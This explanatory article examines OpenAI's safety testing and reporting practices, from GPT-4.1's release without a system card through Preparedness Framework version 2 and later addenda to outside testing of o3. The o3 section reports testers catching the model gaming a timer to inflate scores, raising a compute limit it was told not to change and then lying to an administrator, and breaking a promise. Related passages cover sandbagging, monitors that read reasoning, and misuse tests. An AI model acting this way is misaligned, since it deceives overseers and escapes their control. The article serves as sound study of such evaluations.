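An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. According to CyberScoop's later article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI responded to a question about the policy by pointing to its new Preparedness Framework, which covers releases with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address. It also pointed to a 2023 statement that gave priority to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", the same scope as the White House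 commitments.

OpenAI published its new framework on April 15, a day after it launched GPT-4.1, although CyberScoop described the model as the first released since OpenAI changed its testing policy. OpenAI may well have already applied the same test internally, but customers could not have read it at launch.

On May 14, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* quoted Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer, as saying OpenAI had built the model for developers. GPT-4.1 remained in ChatGPT for about nine months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model there on February 13, with no change to the API at that time.

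Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller explanation when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. He said that the model built on the safety work for GPT-4o and matched it on OpenAI's standard safety evaluations. He added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new type of input or output, such as speech, and no new way of interacting with the model, and that it did not surpass o3 in intelligence. He acknowledged that the safety considerations were substantial but said they differed from those for frontier models. On the same day, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for safety test results.

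His explanation answers the suspicion that OpenAI had not tested GPT-4.1 at all, but it is not a preparedness determination. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI had separated general safety tests, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, from tests for severe risks. A model could match GPT-4o on the general safety tests and still be much better at hacking or AI research.

### Whether GPT-4.1 needed a report

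OpenAI's best argument is that a preparedness report should warn the public about new severe risks. If the company has already tested a stronger model and found it safe enough to release, a weaker model with the same types of inputs and outputs is unlikely to add new risks. Without a report on the weaker model, testers and reviewers can spend their time on the models most likely to cross a threshold. GPT-4.1 was not the strongest model on the market either, since it trailed Google's and Anthropic's models on coding benchmarks, according to heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here*.

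The comparison with o3 had more published evidence behind it in May than when GPT-4.1 launched in April, because OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days after GPT-4.1. OpenAI described that card as the first under version 2 of the framework. On the day GPT-4.1 launched, the closest published evidence was the system card for deep research, which ran on an early version of o3.

Thomas Woodside, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's performance gains made a safety report more important, since a more capable model could pose greater risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called system cards the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing, but noted that companies publish them voluntarily.

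Adler also objected that OpenAI's changed framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments," Fortune (2025) reported. In comments quoted by CyberScoop, he accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and said he would rather OpenAI openly withdraw a promise than keep it on paper and ignore it. He complained that the company had not been clear about withdrawing this one. His objection applies only loosely to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI presented it as a new series of models with more recent knowledge, not as a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

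OpenAI's earlier promises give the critics a stronger argument. GPT-4.1 was plainly the kind of new AI system that OpenAI said in 2023 got a system card. The White House commitments are less clear because the word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to the frontier in July 2023, the commitments cover GPT-4.1, which outperformed GPT-4o, itself an improvement on GPT-4. OpenAI relied on the other reading, that "current" refers to the frontier when a model is released, which excludes GPT-4.1. A former employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had done it.

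The launch post also contains the best public evidence on GPT-4.1's capabilities. The table shows some of its scores, in percent.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 33.2 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 49.3 | 38.0 |
| SWE-Lancer (share of freelance pay earned) | 32.6 | 35.1 | 32.1 | 18.0 | 37.3 |
| Aider polyglot, rewriting whole files | 30.7 | 51.6 | 64.6 | 66.7 | not given |
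| Aider polyglot, writing only the changes | 18.2 | 52.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 44.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 46.0 | 66.3 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 69.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.1 | 48.1 | 74.3 | 87.3 | 36.7 |

Test results support Heidecke's claim that GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model. o1 and o3-mini clearly beat it in science, mathematics and the Aider coding exercises. Both were older than o3, and OpenAI had published ratings for them. GPT-4.5 also did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on the science questions.

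The critics are right that GPT-4.1 was much better than GPT-4o at some kinds of coding. It solved 21 percentage points more of the SWE-bench problems than GPT-4o did, and more than either reasoning model. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its systems, but counting them all as failures would lower GPT-4.1's score only to 52.1%. On SWE-Lancer, however, which uses real freelance jobs, GPT-4.1 earned just 2.5 percentage points more of the available pay than GPT-4o. Part of its large gain in writing code changes came from training it specifically to follow the required format.

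OpenAI had used SWE-bench as evidence for its model autonomy ratings. Deep research scored 68% and received a medium rating, which supports OpenAI's view that GPT-4.1 was not more dangerous than models it had already assessed. But GPT-4.1 outscored o3-mini, which also had a medium rating. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scored below 40% and received low ratings. On this result alone, GPT-4.1 looks more like a medium-risk model than a low-risk one.

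OpenAI based the rating on several tests, so it could still have decided on low. A medium rating would not have blocked the release under the beta framework, the published policy on launch day. The available scores therefore give no good reason to think that OpenAI was hiding a dangerous result, but they do suggest that GPT-4o's old scorecard was a poor substitute for a new one. A short addendum with the four ratings and the main test scores would have taken little work and settled the matter.

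Whether GPT-4.1 introduced new ways of interacting is also less clear-cut than Heidecke suggested. The model still took text and images and produced text, so it added no new modality. But OpenAI advertised it as considerably better at powering agents, and its larger input limit let it work through an entire large codebase. Both changes could affect what someone can do with the model.

### What outsiders found

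Soon after GPT-4.1's release, SplxAI, a company that sells adversarial testing of AI systems, compared it with GPT-4o. According to CyberScoop, SplxAI's researchers set up a chatbot as a financial adviser and gave it instructions with 11 security rules, covering problems such as leaked data, harmful content and attempts to bypass its restrictions. They had developed the instructions for GPT-4o and reused them for GPT-4.1. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse.

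The researchers first tried to fix the problem by adding OpenAI's recommended wording for GPT-4.1 to the existing instructions, but this did not help and in some cases increased the error rate. They got better results when they rewrote the instructions from scratch, following OpenAI's guidance throughout, but this took four to five hours and produced almost 1,400 words. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist who worked on the tests, said GPT-4.1 performed very well on specific tasks, but that it was difficult to tell it not to do anything else, because "everything else" is hard to spell out.

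This fits what OpenAI said in its launch post. Early testers had found GPT-4.1 more literal, and OpenAI recommended giving it explicit, specific instructions. GPT-4.1 may need a rule for a case where GPT-4o would have inferred what to do. Some of the threefold difference therefore probably reflects instructions written for GPT-4o, and not only a weaker tendency to refuse misuse.

SplxAI also had a commercial interest in finding problems, and a ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since an increase from 1% to 3% would be much less serious than one from 20% to 60%. Still, the test resembles what many companies would do. Jurinčić expected businesses to switch because OpenAI marketed GPT-4.1 as a successor to GPT-4o, and a company without security specialists would probably keep its old instructions.

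The result has little bearing on catastrophic risk, since a financial chatbot wandering off topic is very different from a model helping someone build a weapon. But a system card would still have been useful. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI reported how well the model followed a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, users tried to trick a mathematics tutor into giving away the answer. GPT-4o resisted 33% of the time, GPT-4.5 77% and o1 95%. With the same test for GPT-4.1, developers could have seen how well it resisted before they switched.

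A team led by Owain Evans, an AI researcher at Oxford, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws, then asked them questions on unrelated subjects. Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers substantially more often than GPT-4o. Neither model gave such answers after similar training on secure code, so the flawed code seems to have caused the change. The encyclopedia entry *GPT 4.1* lists this work and SplxAI's as independent evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, meaning more prone to behave in ways its developers did not intend.

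The two experiments measured different things, and Evans's results describe a fine-tuned model, not the one OpenAI released. The results matter because OpenAI lets API customers fine-tune its models, so a customer could cause a similar change by accident with poor training data. Heidecke said GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4o on the standard safety evaluations, but those evaluations would not reveal this difference if OpenAI ran them only on the model as released.

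## The April 2025 rule for which releases must be assessed and reported

OpenAI relied on version 2 of its Preparedness Framework when it defended releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. Section 3.2 covers which releases OpenAI must test for severe risks. The promise to publish results, in section 5.2, has a different scope. The framework can therefore require OpenAI to assess a release without clearly requiring it to publish the results.

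### The thresholds

Version 2 has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in place of the beta framework's four levels. They apply to three tracked categories.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle without people |
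| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

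OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development too.

Version 2 of the framework no longer includes persuasion as a category. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that it would handle the risk through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. GPT-4.5's most striking results were in persuasion, but a similar jump in persuasion results would not bring a new model under version 2.

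### Which releases OpenAI must assess

The framework applies to any new or updated release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. In a Safeguards Report, which is an internal document, staff list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. A second internal document, the Capabilities Report, contains the test results. It was formerly called the Preparedness Scorecard, according to OpenAI's announcement of version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

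A model that can help novices make a known biological weapon reaches the High threshold in biology. If OpenAI has already built and documented safeguards for one such model, and they also address the risk from a later model with the same ability, that ability alone does not bring the later model under the framework. The later model would be covered if it had a plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or Critical in biology. OpenAI expected most releases to need few new safeguards.

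OpenAI gives four examples of releases that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3;
- any agentic system that substantially extends the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use;
- any significant change in how it offers an existing model, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, for example when it lets customers fine-tune the model or releases the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network);
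- incremental updates and distilled models, meaning smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, if their capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount.

The rule also covers existing models. OpenAI might have to reassess a two-year-old model if it decides to let people download it. The examples do not fit the general test exactly, because the first includes every frontier model, even one whose risks existing safeguards already address.

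The fourth example is difficult to apply because nobody can discover an unexpected increase in capability without testing for it. OpenAI must therefore do some testing, or make a forecast, before it knows whether a full assessment is required. The framework does not specify how much preliminary testing a small update should get.

In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a model it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (compresses by storing its numbers less precisely) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This applies only if OpenAI found that the original model did not cross a High threshold and has no reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The footnote therefore does not cover models derived from one that OpenAI already treats as High. The term "safety measures" also may or may not include tests.

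If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision, whereas on releases it can only make recommendations. But OpenAI does not say who must bring unclear cases to the group, and a team that considers a release plainly exempt may never consult it.

### Which results OpenAI promises to publish

In section 5.2, OpenAI promises to release information about its preparedness results for "major deployments". It lists four things to publish:

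- the scope of the testing;
- capability evaluations for each tracked category;
- its reasoning for the decision to release;
- any other context about the model's development or capabilities that was decisive.

If the model exceeds a High threshold, OpenAI will also describe its safeguards. It may redact or summarize the results and the safeguards where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety.

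The list goes further than the White House commitments, particularly by including evaluations in every tracked category and OpenAI's reasoning. But "major" is undefined, nobody is responsible for deciding unclear cases, and the clause sets no deadline.

In the announcement, OpenAI made a broader promise to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The word "with" suggests publication at launch, although two of those reports had come out weeks later.

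Neither document defines "frontier", so the six examples are the best guide to what OpenAI meant. They suggest a broad meaning. o3-mini was a small model, and Operator was an agent built on GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is the oddest example, because OpenAI said in the first version of its card that it was not a frontier model. If those three were frontier releases, it is hard to see why GPT-4.1 was not.

The two promises can also cover different models. A cheap model that becomes the default for most ChatGPT users would be a major deployment by any ordinary measure, even if it were not at the frontier. A very capable agent that only OpenAI's staff use falls under the assessment rule, but the company could argue that it is not a major deployment. California law later defined a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which is easier to apply but a weaker indicator of danger.

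OpenAI also publishes safety reports that have little to do with the tracked categories. In November 2026, the recent reports listed on its *Deployment safety* page included one on an image generator and one on a classifier for child sexual abuse images. The existence of a system card therefore does not mean that OpenAI considered the release covered by the framework.

### What particular releases received

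The framework has no rule for choosing between a full system card, an addendum and no separate report. The table shows what OpenAI did for several releases that were smaller, cheaper or closely related to another model.

| Release | Report | Determination |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Full card shared with o3 | Below High in all three categories |
| o3-pro | None of its own | None of its own |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Addendum to the GPT-5 card | High in biology and chemistry only |
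| GPT-5.5 Pro | Included in the GPT-5.5 card | Based mainly on GPT-5.5's results |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Its own card | High in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | Full card shared with GPT-5.6 Sol | High in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card | Critical in cybersecurity |

#### Pro versions

The "pro" version of a model spends longer on each answer. OpenAI recommended o3-pro for difficult questions where reliability matters more than speed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds the o3-pro model to ChatGPT today*. When OpenAI released o3-pro on June 10, 2025, it referred users to the o3 card for safety details because the two shared an underlying model.

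Whether this was consistent with the framework depends on whether o3-pro was a new model or a setting of o3. If it was a new model, it was at the frontier by almost any definition. Epoch AI's *o3-pro* page ranks it first of the 121 models tracked at its release, using an index that combines many benchmarks. A setting of o3 would have needed a new assessment only if the extra thinking time made the o3 reports no longer reasonably applicable.

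The scores give OpenAI some support. Epoch AI gives o3-pro and o3 the same overall score, 147. o3-pro did better on a test of understanding long stories (97% against 89%) but slightly worse on a set of visual puzzles (59% against 61%). The extra time does not seem to have produced a very different model. But these tests do not measure hacking or biological expertise, where greater reliability could matter because one wrong step can make a long attack or laboratory procedure fail.

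OpenAI explained its approach more fully in the GPT-5.5 card. GPT-5.5 Pro runs the same network as the ordinary version but does more computation in parallel while it answers, so OpenAI generally relies on the ordinary version's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. It tests Pro separately when it judges that the parallel computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi summarized this as testing Pro only where it matters, and noted that Pro uses vastly more computing power.

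Using the ordinary version's scores as a proxy for Pro is a sensible way to avoid running every test twice, and readers of the card can at least see which model was tested. But it fits awkwardly with OpenAI's standard in the framework, under which evaluations should approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, including by using "the highest-capability tier of system settings". If Pro is a setting, this standard implies testing Pro. The proxy is safe when the score is far below a threshold, but much less so when it is close.

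#### Mini and Instant models

OpenAI has treated small models more consistently since April 2025 than its handling of GPT-4.1 mini and nano suggests. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed o4-mini together with o3, and OpenAI reported that neither reached High in any category. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave determinations for the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. It treated all three as High in two categories and adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities.

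OpenAI designs its Instant models for quick conversation. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of them that the company treated as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*. A rule that exempted small or fast models would have missed such cases.

#### GPT-5.1's addendum

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covered preparedness in one short paragraph with no scores. The company said it was still treating the models as High in biology and chemistry, with the same safeguards as GPT-5. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it said tests of near-final checkpoints indicated that the models had no plausible chance of reaching High.

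The rest of the addendum is more informative, with tables of results for disallowed content, attempts to bypass the safeguards, and images. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. Outsiders can therefore see small changes in these areas, but not whether hacking ability rose from well below the High threshold to just under it.

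Read literally, the framework may not have required a new assessment of GPT-5.1, because existing safeguards addressed the biological risk and OpenAI said neither of the other High thresholds was within reach. OpenAI ran tests before reaching that conclusion, which is more careful than relying on a forecast. But if GPT-5.1 was a major deployment, one sentence about two categories is a minimal version of the evaluations promised in section 5.2. OpenAI could answer that the clause allows summaries, or that an update to GPT-5 was not major, and the framework does not settle which answer is right.

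#### GPT-6.1 Terra's addendum

GPT-6.1 Terra is a stronger test of the rule because it is cheap and, by OpenAI's determination, very dangerous without safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, it costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Terra and matches GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional computer tasks at a tenth of Astra's price per token. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* that OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and keeps the protections built for Astra. Astra had become the first model at that level on September 1, 2026.

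OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, dated October 26, 2026, reports on Terra. Among other things, OpenAI tested whether Terra would exploit a honeypot, a deliberately planted temptation, while working on difficult hacking problems.

Terra's case shows a weakness in the wording of section 3.2. If the Safeguards Report for Astra already addressed Critical cybersecurity risks, Terra's hacking ability alone would not bring it under the general test. OpenAI would have to assess Terra only if another reason applied, such as Terra being a frontier model. OpenAI reported the determination anyway, but readers could not have been sure from the framework that it would do so.

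The label "addendum" is also a poor guide to how much evidence a report contains. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, include eight biological and chemical evaluations and separate entries for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its structure is closer to that of OpenAI's full *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) than to GPT-5.1's single paragraph. OpenAI has used a third label, "October 2026 update", for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

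### How much discretion OpenAI should have

In April 2025, OpenAI defended a flexible rule by arguing that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. If every update required the same work, specialists would spend much of their time confirming that small changes had made little difference. Some of that work, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, is slow and expensive. OpenAI therefore runs automated tests on every covered model and reserves these "deep dives" for cases where the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

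A fixed rule could also exclude dangerous releases. A rule based on version numbers would exclude a new feature that makes an old model more dangerous, and one based on size or price might have excluded GPT-6.1 Terra. A broad test could cover both cases.

OpenAI decides when it owes a report and can keep its reasons private, so outsiders cannot tell a mistaken exemption from a correct one. Under the framework, OpenAI documents the reports made to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions. Employees can ask for a summary and can report suspected violations, but the public has neither right. When OpenAI releases a model without a preparedness section, outsiders cannot tell whether the group ruled it exempt, whether anyone asked the group, or whether OpenAI assessed the model and decided that the release was not major.

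Version 2 removed the low and medium risk levels, which makes this harder to follow. OpenAI's reason was that they had no practical function, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that this was arguably true. But he had used them to compare models and to judge how close each was to danger, and he was sorry to lose the chart. Unless OpenAI also publishes the scores, readers can't tell whether a model rated "below High" is weak or has nearly reached the threshold.

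The shortage of testers justifies discretion over how deeply to test a release, but it is a much weaker reason for saying nothing, because once OpenAI has decided that a model is exempt, it can explain why without further testing. In the GPT-5.1 paragraph, OpenAI gave no numbers but stated which categories it had considered, what it had concluded and which earlier card it was relying on.

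## The time allowed for safety testing before o3

OpenAI was already facing complaints about how quickly it tested its models when it published version 2 of its framework on April 15, 2025. Four days earlier, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) had reported testers' concerns that the company was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 and the smaller o4-mini on April 16.

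### What the newspaper's sources said

The newspaper's eight unnamed sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), and said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally get "several months". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some had less than a week. A current tester called this "reckless" and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), also mentions fewer resources and less thorough tests. The sources blamed competition from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

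Much of the coverage compared these few days with the six months OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4, which makes the decline look larger than the evidence supports. The six months covered all of GPT-4's testing, while the "days" were the time particular testers had with newer models. A company could test a model for months and still bring in an outside group only for the last week. GPT-4o, whose outside testers had access for almost four months, is a somewhat fairer comparison, although much of their testing concerned the voice mode.

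A second complaint concerned how OpenAI tested for deliberate misuse. The company had promised specialised tests for dangers such as biological weapons. These tests can require custom data, outside experts and fine-tuning on the dangerous task. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. In its o3-mini report, OpenAI mentioned a result from such testing for GPT-4o but gave none for newer models.

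City AM put the complaint more strongly, writing that some researchers believed OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for biological weapons risks. The o3 system card does not support this stronger claim. It describes several biology evaluations, including 350 unpublished virology questions, and OpenAI ran some of them on a version of o3 that would answer any request. But the narrower complaint about fine-tuning still stands, because removing a model's refusals is different from training it to do the dangerous task.

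The third complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept developing them. The Decoder reported that a former technical employee, also unnamed, called this bad practice.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised the company under his own name but did not say how long any test had lasted. He said that no law made AI companies tell the public what their models could do, and that the companies were "all in a rush". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* linked the story to Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, who left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leadership about safety. His departure shows that the tension was not new, but it is not evidence about the schedule for o3.

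The figures of days and months therefore came from anonymous sources. But METR and OpenAI had already published one similar figure, the week METR had with GPT-4.5, and OpenAI published another when it released o3.

### What outside testers did with o3

METR's work on o3 and o4-mini lasted 15 days, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*. That was about twice as long as METR had for GPT-4.5, but this time it had two models to test. The period was longer than the shortest ones in the newspaper's account and far shorter than "several months", so for METR the figure broadly supports the newspaper's sources, but it does not show how long OpenAI's own staff had.

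OpenAI gave METR selected internal test results and some context for interpreting METR's own results. OpenAI said that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates, but METR's evaluation covered earlier checkpoints, as its evaluations of o1 and GPT-4.5 had.

METR published its evaluation of o3 on the day of the launch and called it preliminary. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the organization's o1 report to January 31, 2025, 57 days after that model's release. Readers got METR's account of o3 much sooner, but METR had less time to study the results before publishing.

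METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that o4-mini had the same chance on tasks that take about an hour and a quarter. Both models did better than any other public model and better than METR had projected from earlier progress. METR had estimated 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, but it had since changed its set of tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable.

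METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of all attempts. One task was to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In five of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR scored these attempts as zero.

A model that games a test to look better might also sandbag, meaning do worse on purpose to hide what it can do. METR noticed no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs but warned that the signs would not necessarily appear there. Testers would probably need to examine the model's internal reasoning to detect sandbagging reliably.

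METR did not think its results showed a significant catastrophic risk from o3. It also said that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model. It recommended testing models during development, checking for sandbagging, and allowing for abilities that testers know they have failed to draw out. An extra month with the finished o3 would have helped with the last recommendation but could not have replaced testing during training.

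#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research tested o3 and o4-mini for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that a model's developers or users do not share. Its testers gave the model a goal in the prompt and strongly nudged it to follow it. Both models schemed less than o1 in these tests, but they still sometimes deceived their users.

In one test, Apollo gave the model 100 credits of computing time, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and ran the job. When a system administrator asked about the unusual figure, the model said it had stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for its success. In a different test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in return for administrator rights, but later used the tool.

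Apollo also found that o3 could sabotage another AI system when told to, for instance by planting a hidden weakness. This test measured ability, not inclination, because the model was following an instruction. Apollo thought that neither model was likely to cause catastrophic harm through scheming, but that smaller harms were possible without proper monitoring, such as a model hiding a mistake that leaves faulty code in place. Like METR, it suggested examining the models' internal reasoning further.

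OpenAI did not state how long Apollo had to test the models, which makes Apollo's results harder to interpret than METR's. A lower rate of scheming than o1's is more informative if Apollo had similar time and access when it tested o1.

#### Pattern Labs and the government institutes

Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3's ability to hack. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, seven of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. It sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and abandoned its whole strategy. The company concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

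OpenAI also gave the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute early access. Both tested hacking and biology, and the UK institute also tested chemistry, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. The card's section on outside assessments summarises the findings of METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, but not those of either institute. The only access period it gives is METR's 15 days.

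### How a short test can distort the result

Testers in a hurry will often underestimate a model. As with o1, an agent may fail only because its tools or instructions are poorly suited to it. Testers then have to read the failed attempts, find the cause, change the tools or instructions, and run the task again, and each round takes time.

METR estimated that roughly 70% of o1's remaining failures were probably spurious. Suppose a model passes half of its attempts in the first round of testing. A team that had to stop there would report a 50% pass rate. If 70% of the failures were spurious, fixing them all would raise the rate to 85%, though in practice testers would fix only some of them, so the gain would be smaller.

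In the o3 card, OpenAI again called its results a lower bound on the model's capabilities. An underestimate matters most when a model is close to a threshold. OpenAI rated o3 below High, but it repeated the deep research card's warning about biology and now expected its models to reach the High threshold soon.

Short tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to METR's two figures for cheating, 1% across all tasks and about 21% (five of 24) in the graphics-chip task.

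| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour | Chance of seeing a 21% behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 69% |
| 24 | 21% | over 99% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99% |

Testers who spread 24 attempts over ordinary tasks would probably have seen no cheating, but they would almost certainly have caught it if they had made all 24 at the graphics-chip task. The choice of tasks therefore matters as much as the number of attempts, and a team with a few days may have to leave out the task that would have exposed the problem.

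Rushed testing can make a score too high as well as too low. An automatic grader that relied on the timer would have counted o3's five cheating attempts as excellent results. OpenAI's automatic grader had also marked a few of GPT-4o's failed attempts as passes.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that there was no agreed requirement for methods such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

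Automation is the strongest of these arguments. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout o3's training and on intermediate checkpoints, then tested the launch candidates. So its own testing was not confined to the last few days before release, and at least some of it covered versions very close to the released model. Computers can also repeat a test hundreds of times far more cheaply than people can, which helps detect rare behaviour. Automation is a weaker defence where the automated grader can be fooled, or where experts must judge whether a laboratory plan would work.

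How much it matters that safety tests were run on an earlier checkpoint depends on how the model changed afterwards. A little extra training may make hardly any difference, but the dispute over o1 showed that it can matter. OpenAI could settle the question for each model by running the same automated tests on the checkpoint and the released model and publishing both sets of scores.

The argument about fine-tuning is the least convincing, because OpenAI had set a standard for itself even if other companies had not agreed on one. The beta framework, in which OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions, was still its published policy when the newspaper's story came out.

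### Outside testing after o3

OpenAI gave outside testers more access to GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, than to earlier models. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that this access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models".

METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. This addressed the main gap in the o3 tests. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back on purpose, and also detected many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

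In April 2026, a year after o3's release, OpenAI added a section on the model's reasoning to the o3 card. An AI monitor that could read this reasoning was much better at spotting safety problems than one that saw only o3's actions and final answers. o3 was also poor at controlling its reasoning when asked, succeeding in only about 1% of cases when the reasoning was long. This suggests it would have had trouble hiding its intentions in its reasoning, though following a user's request to control it is not quite the same as choosing to hide something.

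More access of this kind can make up for some lost time, but part of it depends on trust. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR again relied on the model's reasoning and on OpenAI's statements about the model's training and expected capabilities. METR judged that further development posed a low risk in the areas it studied, even if capabilities grew quickly over the next six months. Such a forecast is useful because it also covers models that testers have not yet seen. But METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and o3 had already exceeded METR's earlier projections.

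OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes the company's arrangements with testers. For GPT-5, OpenAI provided early checkpoints and selected internal results. Teams working on hacking and biology could test versions with and without safeguards, and several other organisations could read the model's reasoning. For gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI instead asked outsiders to review its own fine-tuning experiments, because few organisations could run such large ones themselves. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the experiments. This partly answers the complaint about fine-tuning, since OpenAI was testing what a malicious user could train the model to do.

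OpenAI did not commit to a minimum testing period in this account. It did disclose that assessors sign confidentiality agreements and that it reviews and approves their publications, which it says is to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. One contract excerpt treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, while another lets researchers publish non-commercial work on publicly available versions without approval. Where such terms apply, testers are least free to publish while their findings could still affect a release.

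OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the results. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of the models.

OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5, in April 2026, and GPT-5.6, that July, each have a section on outside tests by Apollo for sandbagging, the behaviour that METR could not reliably detect in o3. The GPT-5.6 card also includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it.

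## ChatGPT updates without safety reports and the April 2025 sycophancy rollback

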